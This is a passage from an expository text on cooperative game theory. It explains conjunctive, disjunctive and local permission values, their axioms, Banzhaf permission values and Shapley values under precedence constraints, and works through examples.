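$$\varphi^c_i=\sum_{T:\ i\in\alpha(T)}\frac{\Delta_v(T)}{|\alpha(T)|}.$$

Each coalition's members and all their superiors split the coalition's dividend equally. In the sale, the seller's own dividend of 10 moves to the coalition of the seller and player 2, raising that coalition's dividend from 10 to 20. The dividend of 20 for the seller and player 3 moves to the grand coalition, raising its dividend from −10 to 10. The seller and player 2 each get half of the 20 and a third of the 10, while player 3 gets a third of the 10.

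Superiors also bear part of any negative dividend. Suppose one manager is the direct superior of two workers, either of whom can do a job worth 1. Each worker has a dividend of 1, but the pair has a dividend of −1 because the job needs doing only once. The manager gets $\tfrac12+\tfrac12-\tfrac13=\tfrac23$ and each worker gets $\tfrac16$.

If players produce independently of each other, each player's output is split equally among that player and their superiors, so a player with $b$ superiors keeps $1/(b+1)$ of their own output. Suppose each of the six players in the organization produces 1. Player 6 has three superiors and keeps ¼. Player 1 has no superiors, so she keeps all of her own output and also gets ½ each from players 2 and 3, ⅓ each from players 4 and 5, and ¼ from player 6, for a total of $\tfrac{35}{12}$. Gilles and colleagues interpret these payoffs as a measure of power in the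 hierarchy, because every player would get 1 if no one needed permission.

### When one superior is enough

Under the disjunctive rule, a player who has superiors needs permission from at least one direct superior. That superior must also have permission, so in a hierarchy without directed cycles the player needs a complete chain of superiors up to a player who has none. A coalition can act if every member who has superiors has at least one direct superior in the coalition. As before, each coalition earns the worth of its largest part that can act, and the disjunctive permission value is the Shapley value of this restricted game.

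Directed cycles would be a problem here because the players in a cycle could authorize each other without anyone above them. For example, three players who command each other in a circle would each have a direct superior in their coalition.

The two rules give different results in a diamond-shaped hierarchy. Player 1 commands players 2 and 3, who both command player 4. Only player 4 is productive, with an output of 1. If players 2 and 3 must both agree, all four players are necessary, so the dividend moves from player 4 alone to the grand coalition and each player gets ¼.

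If either manager's permission is enough, player 4 can work in the coalition {1, 2, 4} or in {1, 3, 4}. The restricted game is

$$r^d=u_{\{1,2,4\}}+u_{\{1,3,4\}}-u_{\{1,2,3,4\}}.$$

Each of the two smaller coalitions has a dividend of 1, and the grand coalition has a dividend of −1 because having both managers adds nothing over having one. Players 1 and 4 belong to all three coalitions, so each gets $\tfrac13+\tfrac13-\tfrac14=\tfrac5{12}$. Players 2 and 3 each get $\tfrac13-\tfrac14=\tfrac1{12}$. Player 2 adds value only by joining third, with player 3 last, which happens in 2 of the 24 possible orders of joining.

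*On the stability of flexible permission structures* (Streekstra, 2016) explains the difference between the conjunctive and disjunctive rules using authorizing sets, the smallest coalitions that contain a given group and can act. Each group has exactly one authorizing set under the conjunctive rule but can have several under the disjunctive rule. When there are several, the calculation uses the same alternating sum as for alternative routes in a communication network. A dividend may therefore contribute both positive and negative amounts to the restricted game, even if the original game has only positive dividends.

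### What another arrow does

An extra superior is an extra veto under the conjunctive rule but an extra source of permission under the disjunctive rule. Suppose the diamond at first has no arrow from player 3 to player 4. Player 4 can then work in {1, 2, 4} or in the grand coalition. If the arrow is added, the conjunctive rule removes {1, 2, 4} from the coalitions that can act, because player 3 is missing. The disjunctive rule keeps it and adds {1, 3, 4}. The payoffs change as follows:

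| Who must permit player 4 to work | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 2, the only direct superior | ⅓ | ⅓ | 0 | ⅓ |
| Both players 2 and 3 | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ |
| Either player 2 or player 3 | 5/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 5/12 |

Gilles and Owen (1999), in *Cooperative Games and Disjunctive Permission Structures*, describe the disjunctive case as superiors competing to lead a subordinate. Player 4 benefits from this competition, and so does player 1, whose permission both managers need. The competition cuts player 2's payoff by three quarters.

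In every monotone game, giving another superior to a player $j$ who already has one never raises $j$'s payoff under the conjunctive rule and never lowers it under the disjunctive rule. Coalitions without $j$ are unaffected, because anyone who needed $j$'s permission already could not act through $j$. In coalitions that contain $j$, the set of players who can act stays the same or shrinks under the conjunctive rule, and stays the same or grows under the disjunctive rule. Each of $j$'s marginal contributions therefore changes in the same direction, if it changes at all. Streekstra shows that the result for the conjunctive rule holds even in structures with several players at the top.

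Some arrows make no difference under the conjunctive rule. If player 1 commands player 2 and player 2 commands player 3, player 3 already needs player 1's permission indirectly. Streekstra proves that adding an arrow from 1 to 3 changes nobody's payoff. If only player 3 produces, each player gets ⅓ with or without the arrow. Under the disjunctive rule, the same arrow means player 3 needs only player 1's permission, so players 1 and 3 get ½ each and player 2 gets nothing.

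The two rules coincide if no player has more than one direct superior, because "all" and "at least one" then mean the same thing. *From Hierarchies to Levels* (Álvarez-Mozos, van den Brink and colleagues, 2015) therefore refers only to "the permission value" when the hierarchy is a directed tree. In the sale with an owner, no player has more than one direct superior either, so the payoffs are the same under both rules. The rules allow different coalitions to act if a player in a hierarchy without directed cycles has two direct superiors, A and B. At least one of them, say A, is not above the other. Under the disjunctive rule, the player can then act without A, together with B and everyone above B, but the conjunctive rule also requires A's permission.

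### When only direct superiors must agree

Both rules require permission to come down from the top, but in many organizations a manager can approve a subordinate's work without asking anyone else. Van den Brink and Dietz (2014), in *Games with a Local Permission Structure*, separate the authority to give permission from the ability to produce. Under their local rule, a player needs permission from all direct superiors to produce, but can permit subordinates to work without having permission from anyone.

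For a coalition $S$, let $\lambda(S)$ be the set of members whose direct superiors are all in $S$. The restricted game is $r^l(S)=v(\lambda(S))$, and the local permission value is its Shapley value. Each coalition's dividend is shared only among its members and their direct superiors.

On the chain from 1 to 2 to 3, if only player 3 produces, the local rule gives the players 0, ½ and ½, because players 2 and 3 can earn 1 without player 1. The conjunctive rule gives them ⅓ each, because player 1 could forbid player 2 to give permission. Under the local rule, player 3 is the only producer but still needs player 2's permission, so a list of the coalitions that can act is no longer enough to describe the situation. One also has to know which members produce and which only give permission.

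If player 1 is also a direct superior of player 3, the local rule gives each player ⅓ too. More generally, adding an arrow from every superior to each of their subordinates turns the local rule into the conjunctive rule.

Under the local rule, managers can get a smaller share when the project also needs their own work. If player 3 can do the work on the chain alone, player 2 gets ½. If the project needs work from both players 2 and 3, player 2 needs player 1's permission to work, so all three players are necessary and each gets ⅓. This gives player 2 a reason to appear less useful if players can choose what to contribute or can conceal their skills. Under the conjunctive rule, player 2 gets ⅓ in both cases.

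The organization of six players, each producing 1, shows how the three rules treat different positions:

| Player | Direct superiors | Conjunctive | Disjunctive | Local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 2.92 | 3.17 | 2.33 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.08 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1 and 2 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

Player 2's payoff depends most on the choice of rule. Under the disjunctive rule, player 4 can get permission directly from player 1, so player 2 earns nothing from anyone else's work. Under the local rule, player 2 gets a share of player 4's output but not of player 6's. Player 3 does best under the local rule because it splits player 5's output only with player 5, and not also with player 1.

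### Which organizations fit each rule

The conjunctive rule suits decisions that need several signatures, such as a payment that both a department head and a finance officer must approve, or the sale of a house with two owners. The disjunctive rule suits a team in which any supervisor on duty can approve a request. The choice between them depends on whether work goes ahead when one supervisor agrees and another refuses. Job titles are not enough to determine this, because the two supervisors can have equal rank in either case.

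Superiors also compete only if they do not act together. If players 2 and 3 in the diamond agree to give permission only jointly, they create the conjunctive situation and raise their combined payoff from ⅙ to ½. The disjunctive payoffs are therefore a more convincing prediction if the superiors cannot make such an agreement, or if player 1 can prevent it.

The local rule fits organizations that have permanently delegated the right to approve work. For example, if a lease lets a tenant choose subtenants freely, a subtenant needs the tenant's consent but not the owner's. If the owner can overrule the tenant's choice, the conjunctive rule fits better.

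If one player can veto another's participation in every coalition, existing rules give both the same share of the profit from the second player's work. Alarcón, Gallardo and Jiménez-Losada (2024) consider this unfair or unrealistic in many situations. In *Weighing hierarchical power and active contribution in cooperative games with authorization structure*, they propose a family of rules that reward active work more than position.

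In the sale, the owner gets 5 of the 10 dollars that the object is worth to the seller, just for letting her use it. This split is hard to defend as payment for effort, but it is more plausible as a prediction of bargaining, because the seller gets nothing if the owner refuses. The prediction assumes, however, that the owner's veto is absolute and that he can use it without harming himself. A manager whose own job depends on the team's results may find it much harder to refuse.

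### Partial permission

Wu (2022), in *Games with a Partial Permission Structure and Their Applications*, studies several cases between needing one superior's permission and needing everyone's. In one, a player needs permission from a certain number of direct superiors, which suits some voting situations. Wu, van den Brink and Estevez-Fernandez (2022), in *The locally partial permission value for games with a permission structure*, call this rule the $k$-local approach and treat the local rule and its disjunctive counterpart as special cases.

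Suppose one player produces 1 and needs permission from any $k$ of $m$ direct superiors. The producer is decisive if at least $k$ of them have already arrived. The producer is equally likely to arrive in each of the $m+1$ positions, so the payoffs are

$$\frac{m+1-k}{m+1}\ \text{ for the producer},\qquad \frac{k}{m(m+1)}\ \text{ for each superior}.$$

A producer with three superiors gets ¾ of the payoff if any one of them must agree, ½ if any two (a majority) must agree, and ¼ if all three must agree. The superiors share the rest.

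Another of Wu's rules limits how far up the hierarchy permission must go. A player needs permission from a chain of superiors that either reaches the top or has a given minimum length. Wu notes that such arrangements are common in management. On a chain of four in which only player 4 produces, a minimum length of one gives players 3 and 4 ½ each. A minimum of two gives players 2, 3 and 4 ⅓ each, and a minimum of three gives all four players ¼ each. On this chain, a minimum of one is therefore the same as the local rule, and a minimum of three is the same as the disjunctive rule.

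Under these rules, a player either can or cannot work. *Games with fuzzy permission structure* (Gallardo Morilla, Jiménez Jiménez and colleagues, 2014) extends the conjunctive approach to cases where one player depends only partly on another. In the sale, for example, if the seller depends on the owner for half of what she can do, then without him she is worth 5 alone and 15 with player 3. Every coalition's worth is the average of its worth with no owner and its worth with an owner who has a full veto. The payoffs are therefore averages too: 17½ for the seller, 7½ for player 2 and 5 for player 3.

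In longer chains, degrees of dependence can be combined in different ways. Suppose player 3 depends on player 2 for half of her work, and player 2 depends on player 1 for half of his. Player 3's indirect dependence on player 1 could be a half, if the weakest relation on the chain sets the limit, or a quarter, if the two degrees are multiplied. The same choice arose for communication links, whose strengths could be capacities or probabilities. Players may also depend on a group rather than on individual superiors, as when they need a board's collective consent. *Games with fuzzy authorization structure* (Gallardo Morilla, Jiménez Jiménez and colleagues, 2015) defines a Shapley value for a broader class of structures that can include such cases.

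## Which axioms separate the permission values?

The conjunctive and disjunctive permission values both apply the Shapley value to a restricted game, so one might expect both to keep Shapley's axioms. They keep two of the four. If $D$ is the set of arrows and $f$ is a sharing rule, efficiency and additivity become

$$\sum_{i\in N}f_i(v,D)=v(N),\qquad f(v+w,D)=f(v,D)+f(w,D).$$

Both permission values violate the null player axiom. In the diamond, player 1 commands players 2 and 3, who both command player 4, the only producer. Players 1, 2 and 3 are null players in the unrestricted game, but both rules give them a share for their permission. If null players had to get 0, efficiency would give player 4 the whole payoff of 1 and the hierarchy would make no difference. Both values also violate symmetry. For example, players 1 and 2 are both null players, but the disjunctive rule gives them 5/12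 and 1/12.

Two weaker axioms replace them:

- Inessential player property: a player gets 0 if the player and all their subordinates are null players. In symbols, $f_i(v,D)=0$ if $v(S)=v(S\setminus\{j\})$ for every coalition $S$, both for $j=i$ and for every subordinate $j$ of $i$.
- Necessary player property: in a monotone game, a player without whom nobody can earn anything gets at least as much as anyone else. In symbols, if $v(S)=0$ for every $S$ that does not contain $i$, then $f_i(v,D)\ge f_j(v,D)$ for all $j$.

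Both permission values satisfy the second property because a coalition without a necessary player still earns 0 after the restriction. Removing that player therefore reduces a coalition's worth to 0, and removing someone else instead cannot reduce it by more.

Algaba and van den Brink (2019) point out in *The Shapley Value and Games with Hierarchies* that these axioms give the Shapley value if there are no arrows. Nobody then has subordinates, so an inessential player is a null player. In a unanimity game, all the productive players are necessary, so each must get at least as much as the others, which means they all get the same.

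### Superiors who never earn less

With arrows, the four axioms leave room for several rules. Van den Brink and Gilles (1996), in *Axiomatizations of the Conjunctive Permission Value for Games with Permission Structures*, added structural monotonicity, under which a direct superior in a monotone game gets at least as much as the subordinate:

$$f_i(v,D)\ge f_j(v,D)\quad\text{if there is an arrow from } i \text{ to } j.$$

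The conjunctive permission value is the only rule that satisfies all five axioms.

To see why, take a unanimity game $u_T$ multiplied by a positive number $c$. Every member of $T$ is necessary, so they all get the same amount $a$, and nobody gets more than $a$. By structural monotonicity, a direct superior of a member of $T$ gets at least $a$, and therefore exactly $a$. The same is true of that player's direct superiors, and so on up to the top. Everyone else is inessential and gets 0. If $\alpha(T)$ again stands for $T$ and all its members' superiors, efficiency gives

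$$a=\frac{c}{|\alpha(T)|}.$$

Additivity extends this to negative multiples, because the payoffs in $cu_T$ and $-cu_T$ must add up to those in the game where every coalition is worth 0. Additivity also extends this to all games, since every game is a sum of such multiples. In the resulting formula, each coalition's members and all their superiors split its dividend equally.

A manager's payoff equals a worker's because the necessary player property sets an upper limit on the manager's payoff and structural monotonicity sets a lower limit. No axiom requires this equality directly. The disjunctive rule violates structural monotonicity in the diamond, where player 2 gets 1/12 and her subordinate, player 4, gets 5/12.

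### Deleting an arrow

Both rules satisfy a weaker version of structural monotonicity. Player $i$ completely dominates player $j$ if every path of arrows from the top player to $j$ passes through $i$. Weak structural monotonicity requires that, in a monotone game, a player gets at least as much as any player it completely dominates. In the diamond, player 1 completely dominates everyone else, but players 2 and 3 completely dominate nobody, because player 4 can be reached through either of them.

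What separates the rules is how payoffs change when an arrow disappears. Suppose $j$ has at least two direct superiors, $h$ and $g$, and write $D_{-hj}$ for the hierarchy without the arrow from $h$ to $j$. Each rule satisfies its own fairness axiom, of the form

$$f_j(v,D)-f_j(v,D_{-hj})=f_i(v,D)-f_i(v,D_{-hj}).$$

- Disjunctive fairness requires this for $i=h$, the superior who loses the arrow, and for everyone who completely dominates $h$.
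- Conjunctive fairness requires it for $i=g$, any superior who keeps an arrow to $j$, and for everyone who completely dominates $g$.

Disjunctive fairness is closer than conjunctive fairness to Myerson's axiom for communication links, because it compares the two players at the ends of the deleted arrow.

If one deletes the arrow from 2 to 4 in the diamond, only player 3 can give player 4 permission. Both rules then give ⅓ to players 1, 3 and 4 and nothing to player 2. They start from different payoffs, so the changes differ:

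| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctive, before | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Disjunctive, before | 5/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 5/12 |
| Both, after | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Conjunctive change | +1/12 | −1/4 | +1/12 | +1/12 |
| Disjunctive change | −1/12 | −1/12 | +1/4 | −1/12 |

Each row of changes comes from a single coalition. Under the conjunctive rule, the deletion allows {1, 3, 4} to act without player 2, so each member gains 1/12 and player 2 loses ¼. Under the disjunctive rule, the deletion stops {1, 2, 4} from acting without player 3, so each member loses 1/12 and player 3 gains ¼. The members' changes equal the weight that the Shapley formula gives a coalition of three out of four players, $2!\,1!/4!=1/12$.

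Van den Brink (1997), in *An Axiomatization of the Disjunctive Permission Value for Games with a Permission Structure*, studied hierarchies with one top player and no directed cycles. He proved that the disjunctive permission value is the only rule that satisfies efficiency, additivity, the inessential and necessary player properties, weak structural monotonicity and disjunctive fairness. In 1999 he proved that, for the same hierarchies, replacing disjunctive fairness with conjunctive fairness uniquely characterizes the conjunctive value.

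The diamond shows how much work the last axiom does. Player 4 is necessary and player 1 completely dominates her, so the other axioms give both the same payoff $c$. Disjunctive fairness requires player 2 to lose as much as player 4 when the arrow from 2 to 4 disappears. Player 4's payoff falls from $c$ to ⅓ and player 2's falls to 0, so player 2 must have had $c-⅓$. Deleting the arrow from 3 to 4 instead gives the same result for player 3. By efficiency,

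$$c+(c-\tfrac13)+(c-\tfrac13)+c=1,$$

so $c=5/12$. Under conjunctive fairness, deleting the arrow from 2 to 4 must change the payoffs of players 3 and 4 equally. Both end at ⅓, so both started at $c$. Deleting the other arrow shows that player 2 also had $c$, and therefore $c=¼$.

The general proof works the same way, by induction on the number of arrows. If no player has more than one direct superior, weak structural monotonicity is as strong as the original version and determines the payoffs. Otherwise, fairness relates the remaining unknown payoffs to the payoffs in a hierarchy with one fewer arrow.

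To show that no axiom is redundant, van den Brink gives rules that each break only one of the six in the disjunctive theorem. Most of them are very simple:

| Rule | Payoffs to players 1 to 4 in the diamond | The only axiom it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunctive permission value | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | Disjunctive fairness |
| Shapley value, ignoring the hierarchy | 0, 0, 0, 1 | Weak structural monotonicity |
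| Everything to the top player | 1, 0, 0, 0 | Necessary player property |
| Equal shares for everyone | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | Inessential player property |
| Nothing for anyone | 0, 0, 0, 0 | Efficiency |

A more artificial rule violates only additivity. It gives everything to the top player in games where any one of several players is enough to earn 1, and equals the disjunctive value in all other games.

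### Authority that stops after one level

The local rule, under which only direct superiors need to agree, fails structural monotonicity in a different way. On the chain from 1 to 2 to 3, if only player 3 produces, the rule gives player 1 nothing and gives player 2, her direct subordinate, ½.

Van den Brink and Dietz characterize the local value by keeping efficiency, additivity and the necessary player property and adjusting the other two axioms:

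- Local inessential player property: a player gets 0 if the player and all their direct subordinates are null players, even if someone further down is productive.
- Local structural monotonicity: in a monotone game, a player gets at least as much as each direct subordinate, provided at least one of those subordinates is necessary.

On the chain, players 1 and 2 are both null, so player 1 must get 0. Player 3 is necessary and directly subordinate to player 2, so player 2 must get at least as much as player 3. The uniqueness proof for the conjunctive value now extends only one level above the productive players. In a unanimity game, the productive players and their direct superiors share equally, and everyone else gets nothing.

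The conjunctive and local rules therefore differ on whether a superior should receive a share of what a subordinate two levels down produces. This difference is easier to see from the axioms than from the formulas, but the axioms do not establish which rule is right.

### Antimatroids

Some organizations have rules that no set of arrows can represent under either the conjunctive or the disjunctive reading. Algaba and van den Brink describe a group in which upper-level players 1, 2 and 3 can act freely, while lower-level players 4 and 5 need the approval of a majority of the upper level. A coalition can act if it contains no lower-level players or at least two upper-level players.

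This is neither a conjunctive nor a disjunctive hierarchy. In a conjunctive hierarchy, if two coalitions can act, so can their intersection. Here {1, 2, 4} and {1, 3, 4} can act, but their intersection {1, 4} cannot, because player 4 needs more than one approval. In a disjunctive hierarchy, a smallest coalition that lets a player act is a chain of command, which can form in only one order. Here players 1 and 2 can join {1, 2, 4} in either order before player 4.

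The example is an antimatroid, a family of feasible coalitions with three properties:

- The empty coalition is feasible.
- The union of any two feasible coalitions is feasible.
- Every nonempty feasible coalition has at least one member who can leave so that the remaining coalition is still feasible.

In games on antimatroids, one normally also assumes that every player belongs to some feasible coalition. Conjunctive and disjunctive hierarchies without directed cycles both produce antimatroids. By the union property, every coalition has a single largest feasible part, so one can define the restricted game and take its Shapley value as before.

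Suppose players 4 and 5 earn 1 if both work. The smallest coalitions that can earn this contain both of them and two of the three upper-level players. Each of these three coalitions has a dividend of 1, so the grand coalition has a dividend of −2. Players 4 and 5 each get $\tfrac34-\tfrac25=\tfrac7{20}$, and each upper-level player gets $\tfrac24-\tfrac25=\tfrac1{10}$.

On antimatroids, one fairness axiom covers both the conjunctive and disjunctive versions. If removing a single feasible coalition leaves an antimatroid, the payoffs of all that coalition's members must change by the same amount. In the diamond, that coalition is {1, 2, 4} under the disjunctive rule. Under the conjunctive rule, {1, 3, 4} becomes feasible instead, so the axiom applies in reverse. Fairness and suitable versions of the other five axioms uniquely determine the Shapley value of the restricted game. Fairness is unnecessary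 exactly when the antimatroid comes from a conjunctive hierarchy, which matches the 1996 theorem.

Connected coalitions in a communication graph have a similar description. A family of coalitions consists of the connected coalitions of some graph exactly when it contains the empty coalition, includes every player in at least one coalition and has the following two properties, shown next to those of an antimatroid:

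| | Antimatroid | Connected coalitions |
|---|---|---|
| Which unions are feasible? | Those of any two feasible coalitions | Those of feasible coalitions that share a member |
| How many members can leave, one at a time? | At least one | At least two, if the coalition has two or more members |

The property about which players can leave a coalition implies that every player in a communication graph forms a feasible coalition alone, whereas in a hierarchy only players who need nobody's permission do.

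Algaba and van den Brink discuss families that only have to satisfy the weaker property in each row. These include both types but still leave out some simple situations. In one of their examples, a homeowner has a contract to sell only through an agent, and there are two possible buyers. A coalition can trade if it includes the owner, the agent and at least one buyer. If anyone leaves the coalition of the owner, the agent and one buyer, trade becomes impossible, so the family of trading coalitions lacks the property that members can leave one at a time.

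### Giving every coalition the same weight

The Shapley value makes every order of joining equally likely. The Banzhaf value, which grew out of a measure of voting power that John Banzhaf proposed in 1965, makes every coalition of the other players equally likely:

$$\beta_i(v)=\frac1{2^{n-1}}\sum_{S\not\ni i}\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{\Delta_v(S)}{2^{|S|-1}}.$$

Each member of a coalition of size $s$ gets $1/2^{s-1}$ of the coalition's dividend rather than $1/s$. These shares are equal for coalitions of one or two players, but in larger coalitions the members' shares add up to less than the whole dividend.

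Van den Brink (2010), in *Axiomatizations of Banzhaf permission values for games with a permission structure*, applies this value to the conjunctive and disjunctive restricted games. In the diamond, the payoffs are:

| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disjunctive | 3/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 3/8 | 1 |
| Conjunctive | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| Either, without the arrow from 2 to 4 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

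Both fairness axioms still hold for their respective rules, and players 2 and 3 get a total of ¼ in every row. Van den Brink calls this property power split neutrality. If two players are direct superiors of the same subordinate, removing one's authority over that subordinate does not change their combined payoff. The Shapley value does not have this property. Removing the arrow from 2 to 4 raises the combined payoff of players 2 and 3 from ⅙ to ⅓ under the disjunctive rule and lowers it from ½ to ⅓ under the conjunctive rule.

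The reason is that the Banzhaf payoffs of any two players $h$ and $g$ in a restricted game $r$ add up to

$$\beta_h(r)+\beta_g(r)=\frac1{2^{n-2}}\sum_{S\not\ni h,g}\bigl[r(S\cup\{h,g\})-r(S)\bigr].$$

This sum includes only coalitions that contain both players or neither. In the diamond, deleting the arrow changes the worth of just one coalition, which contains only one of the two managers.

Van den Brink states the property for all hierarchies with one top player and no directed cycles. It holds if the two superiors have the same direct superiors, but can fail otherwise. Suppose the diamond has a fifth player between players 1 and 2, so that player 2 needs player 5's permission. Under the conjunctive rule, all five players are necessary and each gets 1/16, so players 2 and 3 get 1/8 together. Without the arrow from 2 to 4, only players 1, 3 and 4 are necessary. Player 3 then gets 1/4 and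 player 2 gets 0, so their total doubles. Van den Brink's uniqueness theorem for the Banzhaf permission values uses the general version of the property as an axiom, so it would need a narrower one.

Two other axioms in that theorem concern a player who splits into two. In a vertical split, the player gains a new supervisor whose only task is to approve that player's work. In a horizontal split, a player without subordinates gains a colleague at the same level, and neither can produce without the other. In both cases, the two players together must get what the original player got. Suppose player 1 commands player 2, who produces 1, so that each gets ½. If player 2 adds a supervisor between them, the Shapley value gives each of the three players ⅓, so player 2 and the supervisor together get ⅔. The Banzhaf value gives each player ¼, so player 2 and the supervisor together still get ½.

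The drawback is that only ¾ of the payoff is now distributed. The Banzhaf permission values satisfy efficiency only for games with one player. Rescaling the payoffs to add up to 1 would restore efficiency but destroy the neutrality, since the three players would again get ⅓ each. The Banzhaf value can therefore measure influence, but it does not by itself determine how to divide a profit. Van den Brink, Bilbao and colleagues extend its axioms to games on antimatroids and apply the results to auctions.

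### Efficiency and collusion

The Banzhaf value raises the same problem in communication networks. In the sale on the line 1-2-3, it gives 17½ to the seller, 7½ to player 2 and 2½ to player 3, which leaves 2½ of the 30 dollars undistributed. If all three players are linked, the payoffs are 22½, 2½ and 7½, which add up to 32½, more than the 30 dollars available.

Collusion neutrality requires that if two players agree that neither will act without the other, their combined payoff stays the same. Van den Brink notes that no rule for unrestricted games satisfies collusion neutrality, efficiency and the null player axiom together.

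A three-player example shows why. Suppose players 1 and 2 can earn 1 together and player 3 is a null player, so players 1 and 2 share the whole 1. If player 2 now colludes with player 3, all three players become necessary, and players 2 and 3 together must get what player 2 had before. If player 1 colludes with player 3 instead, the result is the same game, and players 1 and 3 together must get what player 1 had before. Adding these two conditions shows that the payoffs of players 1 and 2 plus twice the payoff of player 3 equal 1. By efficiency, the three payoffs also add up to 1, so player 3 must get 0. The same argument applies to each of the other players, so nobody gets anything, which contradicts efficiency.

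A graph can remove the conflict if only neighbours can collude. On the line 1-2-3, players 1 and 3 cannot collude directly, so one step of the argument for the conflict is missing. Van den Brink shows that on graphs without cycles, the average tree solution satisfies component efficiency and collusion neutrality between neighbours, and gives 0 to any player who adds nothing to the restricted game. This rule makes each player in turn the root of the tree, pays every player what their branch earns beyond the smaller branches below it, and averages the results.

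A drawback of the average tree solution is that payoffs can depend on a link that never helps anyone earn anything. If players 1, 2 and 3 are linked in a line, and players 1 and 2 can earn 1 together, the solution gives ⅓ to player 1 and ⅔ to player 2, because player 2 is also linked to player 3. Without that link, players 1 and 2 would get ½ each. The Myerson and Banzhaf values ignore such a link.

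### Do the axioms justify a rule?

The two fairness theorems describe well how the conjunctive and disjunctive values differ, but they are a weak reason to prefer either. It is hard to say from fairness alone whether player 4 should share her gain or loss with the superior who loses authority over her or with the one who keeps it. The answer depends on whether each additional superior adds a veto or another possible source of permission. Someone who knows which is true can write down the restricted game without appealing to fairness.

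The axioms can still help find out which is true. One could ask people in an organization whether a subordinate would gain or lose if one of her superiors lost authority over her. They would not have to assign a worth to every coalition.

Structural monotonicity is a stronger claim about pay, and it is easy to dispute. Football clubs often pay their best players more than the coach who decides whether they play. This makes the axiom unconvincing as a general principle for salaries. It does not refute the conjunctive value as a measure of power over a project, since the coach's veto may not be absolute and the club may be able to replace the coach. Anyone who thinks, as Alarcón and colleagues do, that active work should earn more than the power to veto it has to reject structural monotonicity, even if the other four axioms seem reasonable.

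*The Average Tree Permission Value for Games with a Permission Tree* (van den Brink, Herings and colleagues, 2013) applies the average tree solution to the restricted game of a hierarchy in which everyone but the top player has exactly one direct superior. The resulting rule keeps efficiency, additivity and the inessential player property, and adds a form of collusion neutrality. On the chain from 1 to 2 to 3, with player 1 at the top, if only player 2 produces, the rule gives player 1 ⅓ and player 2 ⅔, whereas the conjunctive value gives them ½ each. Without player 3, player 2 would get only ½ under the new rule, so she could raise her payoff by taking on a subordinate who does nothing and gets nothing.

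## What if the structure limits the order in which players join?

In 1992, Ulrich Faigle and Walter Kern proposed a rule that, unlike the permission values, does not change the worth of any coalition. It averages each player's marginal contribution over only the orders of joining that the hierarchy allows.

Under precedence constraints, players can join only after all their subordinates have joined, so the arrows represent dependence rather than command. Algaba, van den Brink and Dietz (2017), in *Power Measures and Solutions for Games Under Precedence Constraints*, give the example of tasks on a server, some of which cannot start until others have finished. On a building site, a roofer cannot start before the walls are up, so the arrow runs from the roofer to the bricklayer. The roofer is the bricklayer's superior in the graph, though neither gives the other orders.

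The payoffs depend heavily on whether superiors join before or after their subordinates. Suppose again that the seller is the direct superior of both buyers in the sale. If she had to join first, she would get 10 and the buyers would get 5 and 15. Under Faigle and Kern's rule she joins last, so she adds the full 30 and the buyers get nothing.

### Averaging over fewer orders

An order is admissible if every player comes after all their subordinates. The precedence Shapley value gives each player their average marginal contribution over all admissible orders, weighted equally. If there are no arrows, every order is admissible and the result is the ordinary Shapley value.

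Faigle and Kern's own example has four players, with arrows from 3 to 1, from 3 to 2 and from 4 to 2. Suppose players 1, 2 and 4 earn 1 together, nobody earns anything without all three of them, and player 3 adds nothing. Player 3 has to wait for players 1 and 2, and player 4 has to wait for player 2. Only five of the 24 orders are admissible:

| Admissible order | Who completes the group of 1, 2 and 4 |
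|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 |
| 1, 2, 4, 3 | 4 |
| 2, 1, 3, 4 | 4 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 4 |
| 2, 4, 1, 3 | 1 |

The payoffs are therefore ⅕, 0, 0 and ⅘. Player 2 is as necessary as players 1 and 4, but she gets nothing because she can never be the last of the three to arrive.

There is also a formula like Shapley's, which Ay, Polani and Virgo (2019) state in *Information Decomposition Based on Cooperative Game Theory*. A coalition is feasible here if it contains all its members' subordinates. If $e(S)$ is the number of admissible orders of the members of $S$ on their own, with $e(\emptyset)=1$, the payoff of player $i$ is

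$$H_i=\sum_{S}\frac{e(S\setminus\{i\})\;e(N\setminus S)}{e(N)}\,\bigl[v(S)-v(S\setminus\{i\})\bigr],$$

where the sum runs over the feasible coalitions that contain $i$ but none of $i$'s superiors. In the example, player 4 adds 1 when joining players 1 and 2, who can come in two orders, and also when joining players 1, 2 and 3, who can come in two orders as well. This gives $\tfrac25+\tfrac25=\tfrac45$.

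### Why the last player gets the credit

The hierarchical strength of player $i$ in a feasible coalition $S$ is the share of admissible orders in which $i$ is the last member of $S$ to join. In the coalition of players 1, 2 and 4, the strengths are ⅕, 0 and ⅘. The precedence Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies efficiency and three other properties:

- Linearity: additivity holds, and multiplying every worth by a number multiplies every payoff by the same number.
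- Null player property: a player who adds nothing in any admissible order gets 0.
- Hierarchical strength: in the unanimity game on a feasible coalition $S$, the members' payoffs are proportional to their hierarchical strengths in $S$.

The null player property is more demanding here than in Shapley's theorem. Player 2 counts as a null player because she adds nothing in any of the five allowed orders, even though the other players cannot earn anything without her.

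The hierarchical strength axiom largely determines the value. In Shapley's theorem, symmetry gives equal shares in a unanimity game without mentioning orders. Here the axiom refers to the orders directly and assumes that they all count equally. The argument for it, as Ay and colleagues explain, is that the last player to join decides whether the coalition forms.

This argument is weak when everyone can foresee the later steps. If a house is worth 1 when finished and nothing before, the only admissible order is bricklayer, then roofer, and the roofer gets the whole payoff. But the bricklayer, foreseeing this, could refuse to start. Shapley used random orders to treat players alike, and a rule that uses the actual order of work instead rewards players for joining late.

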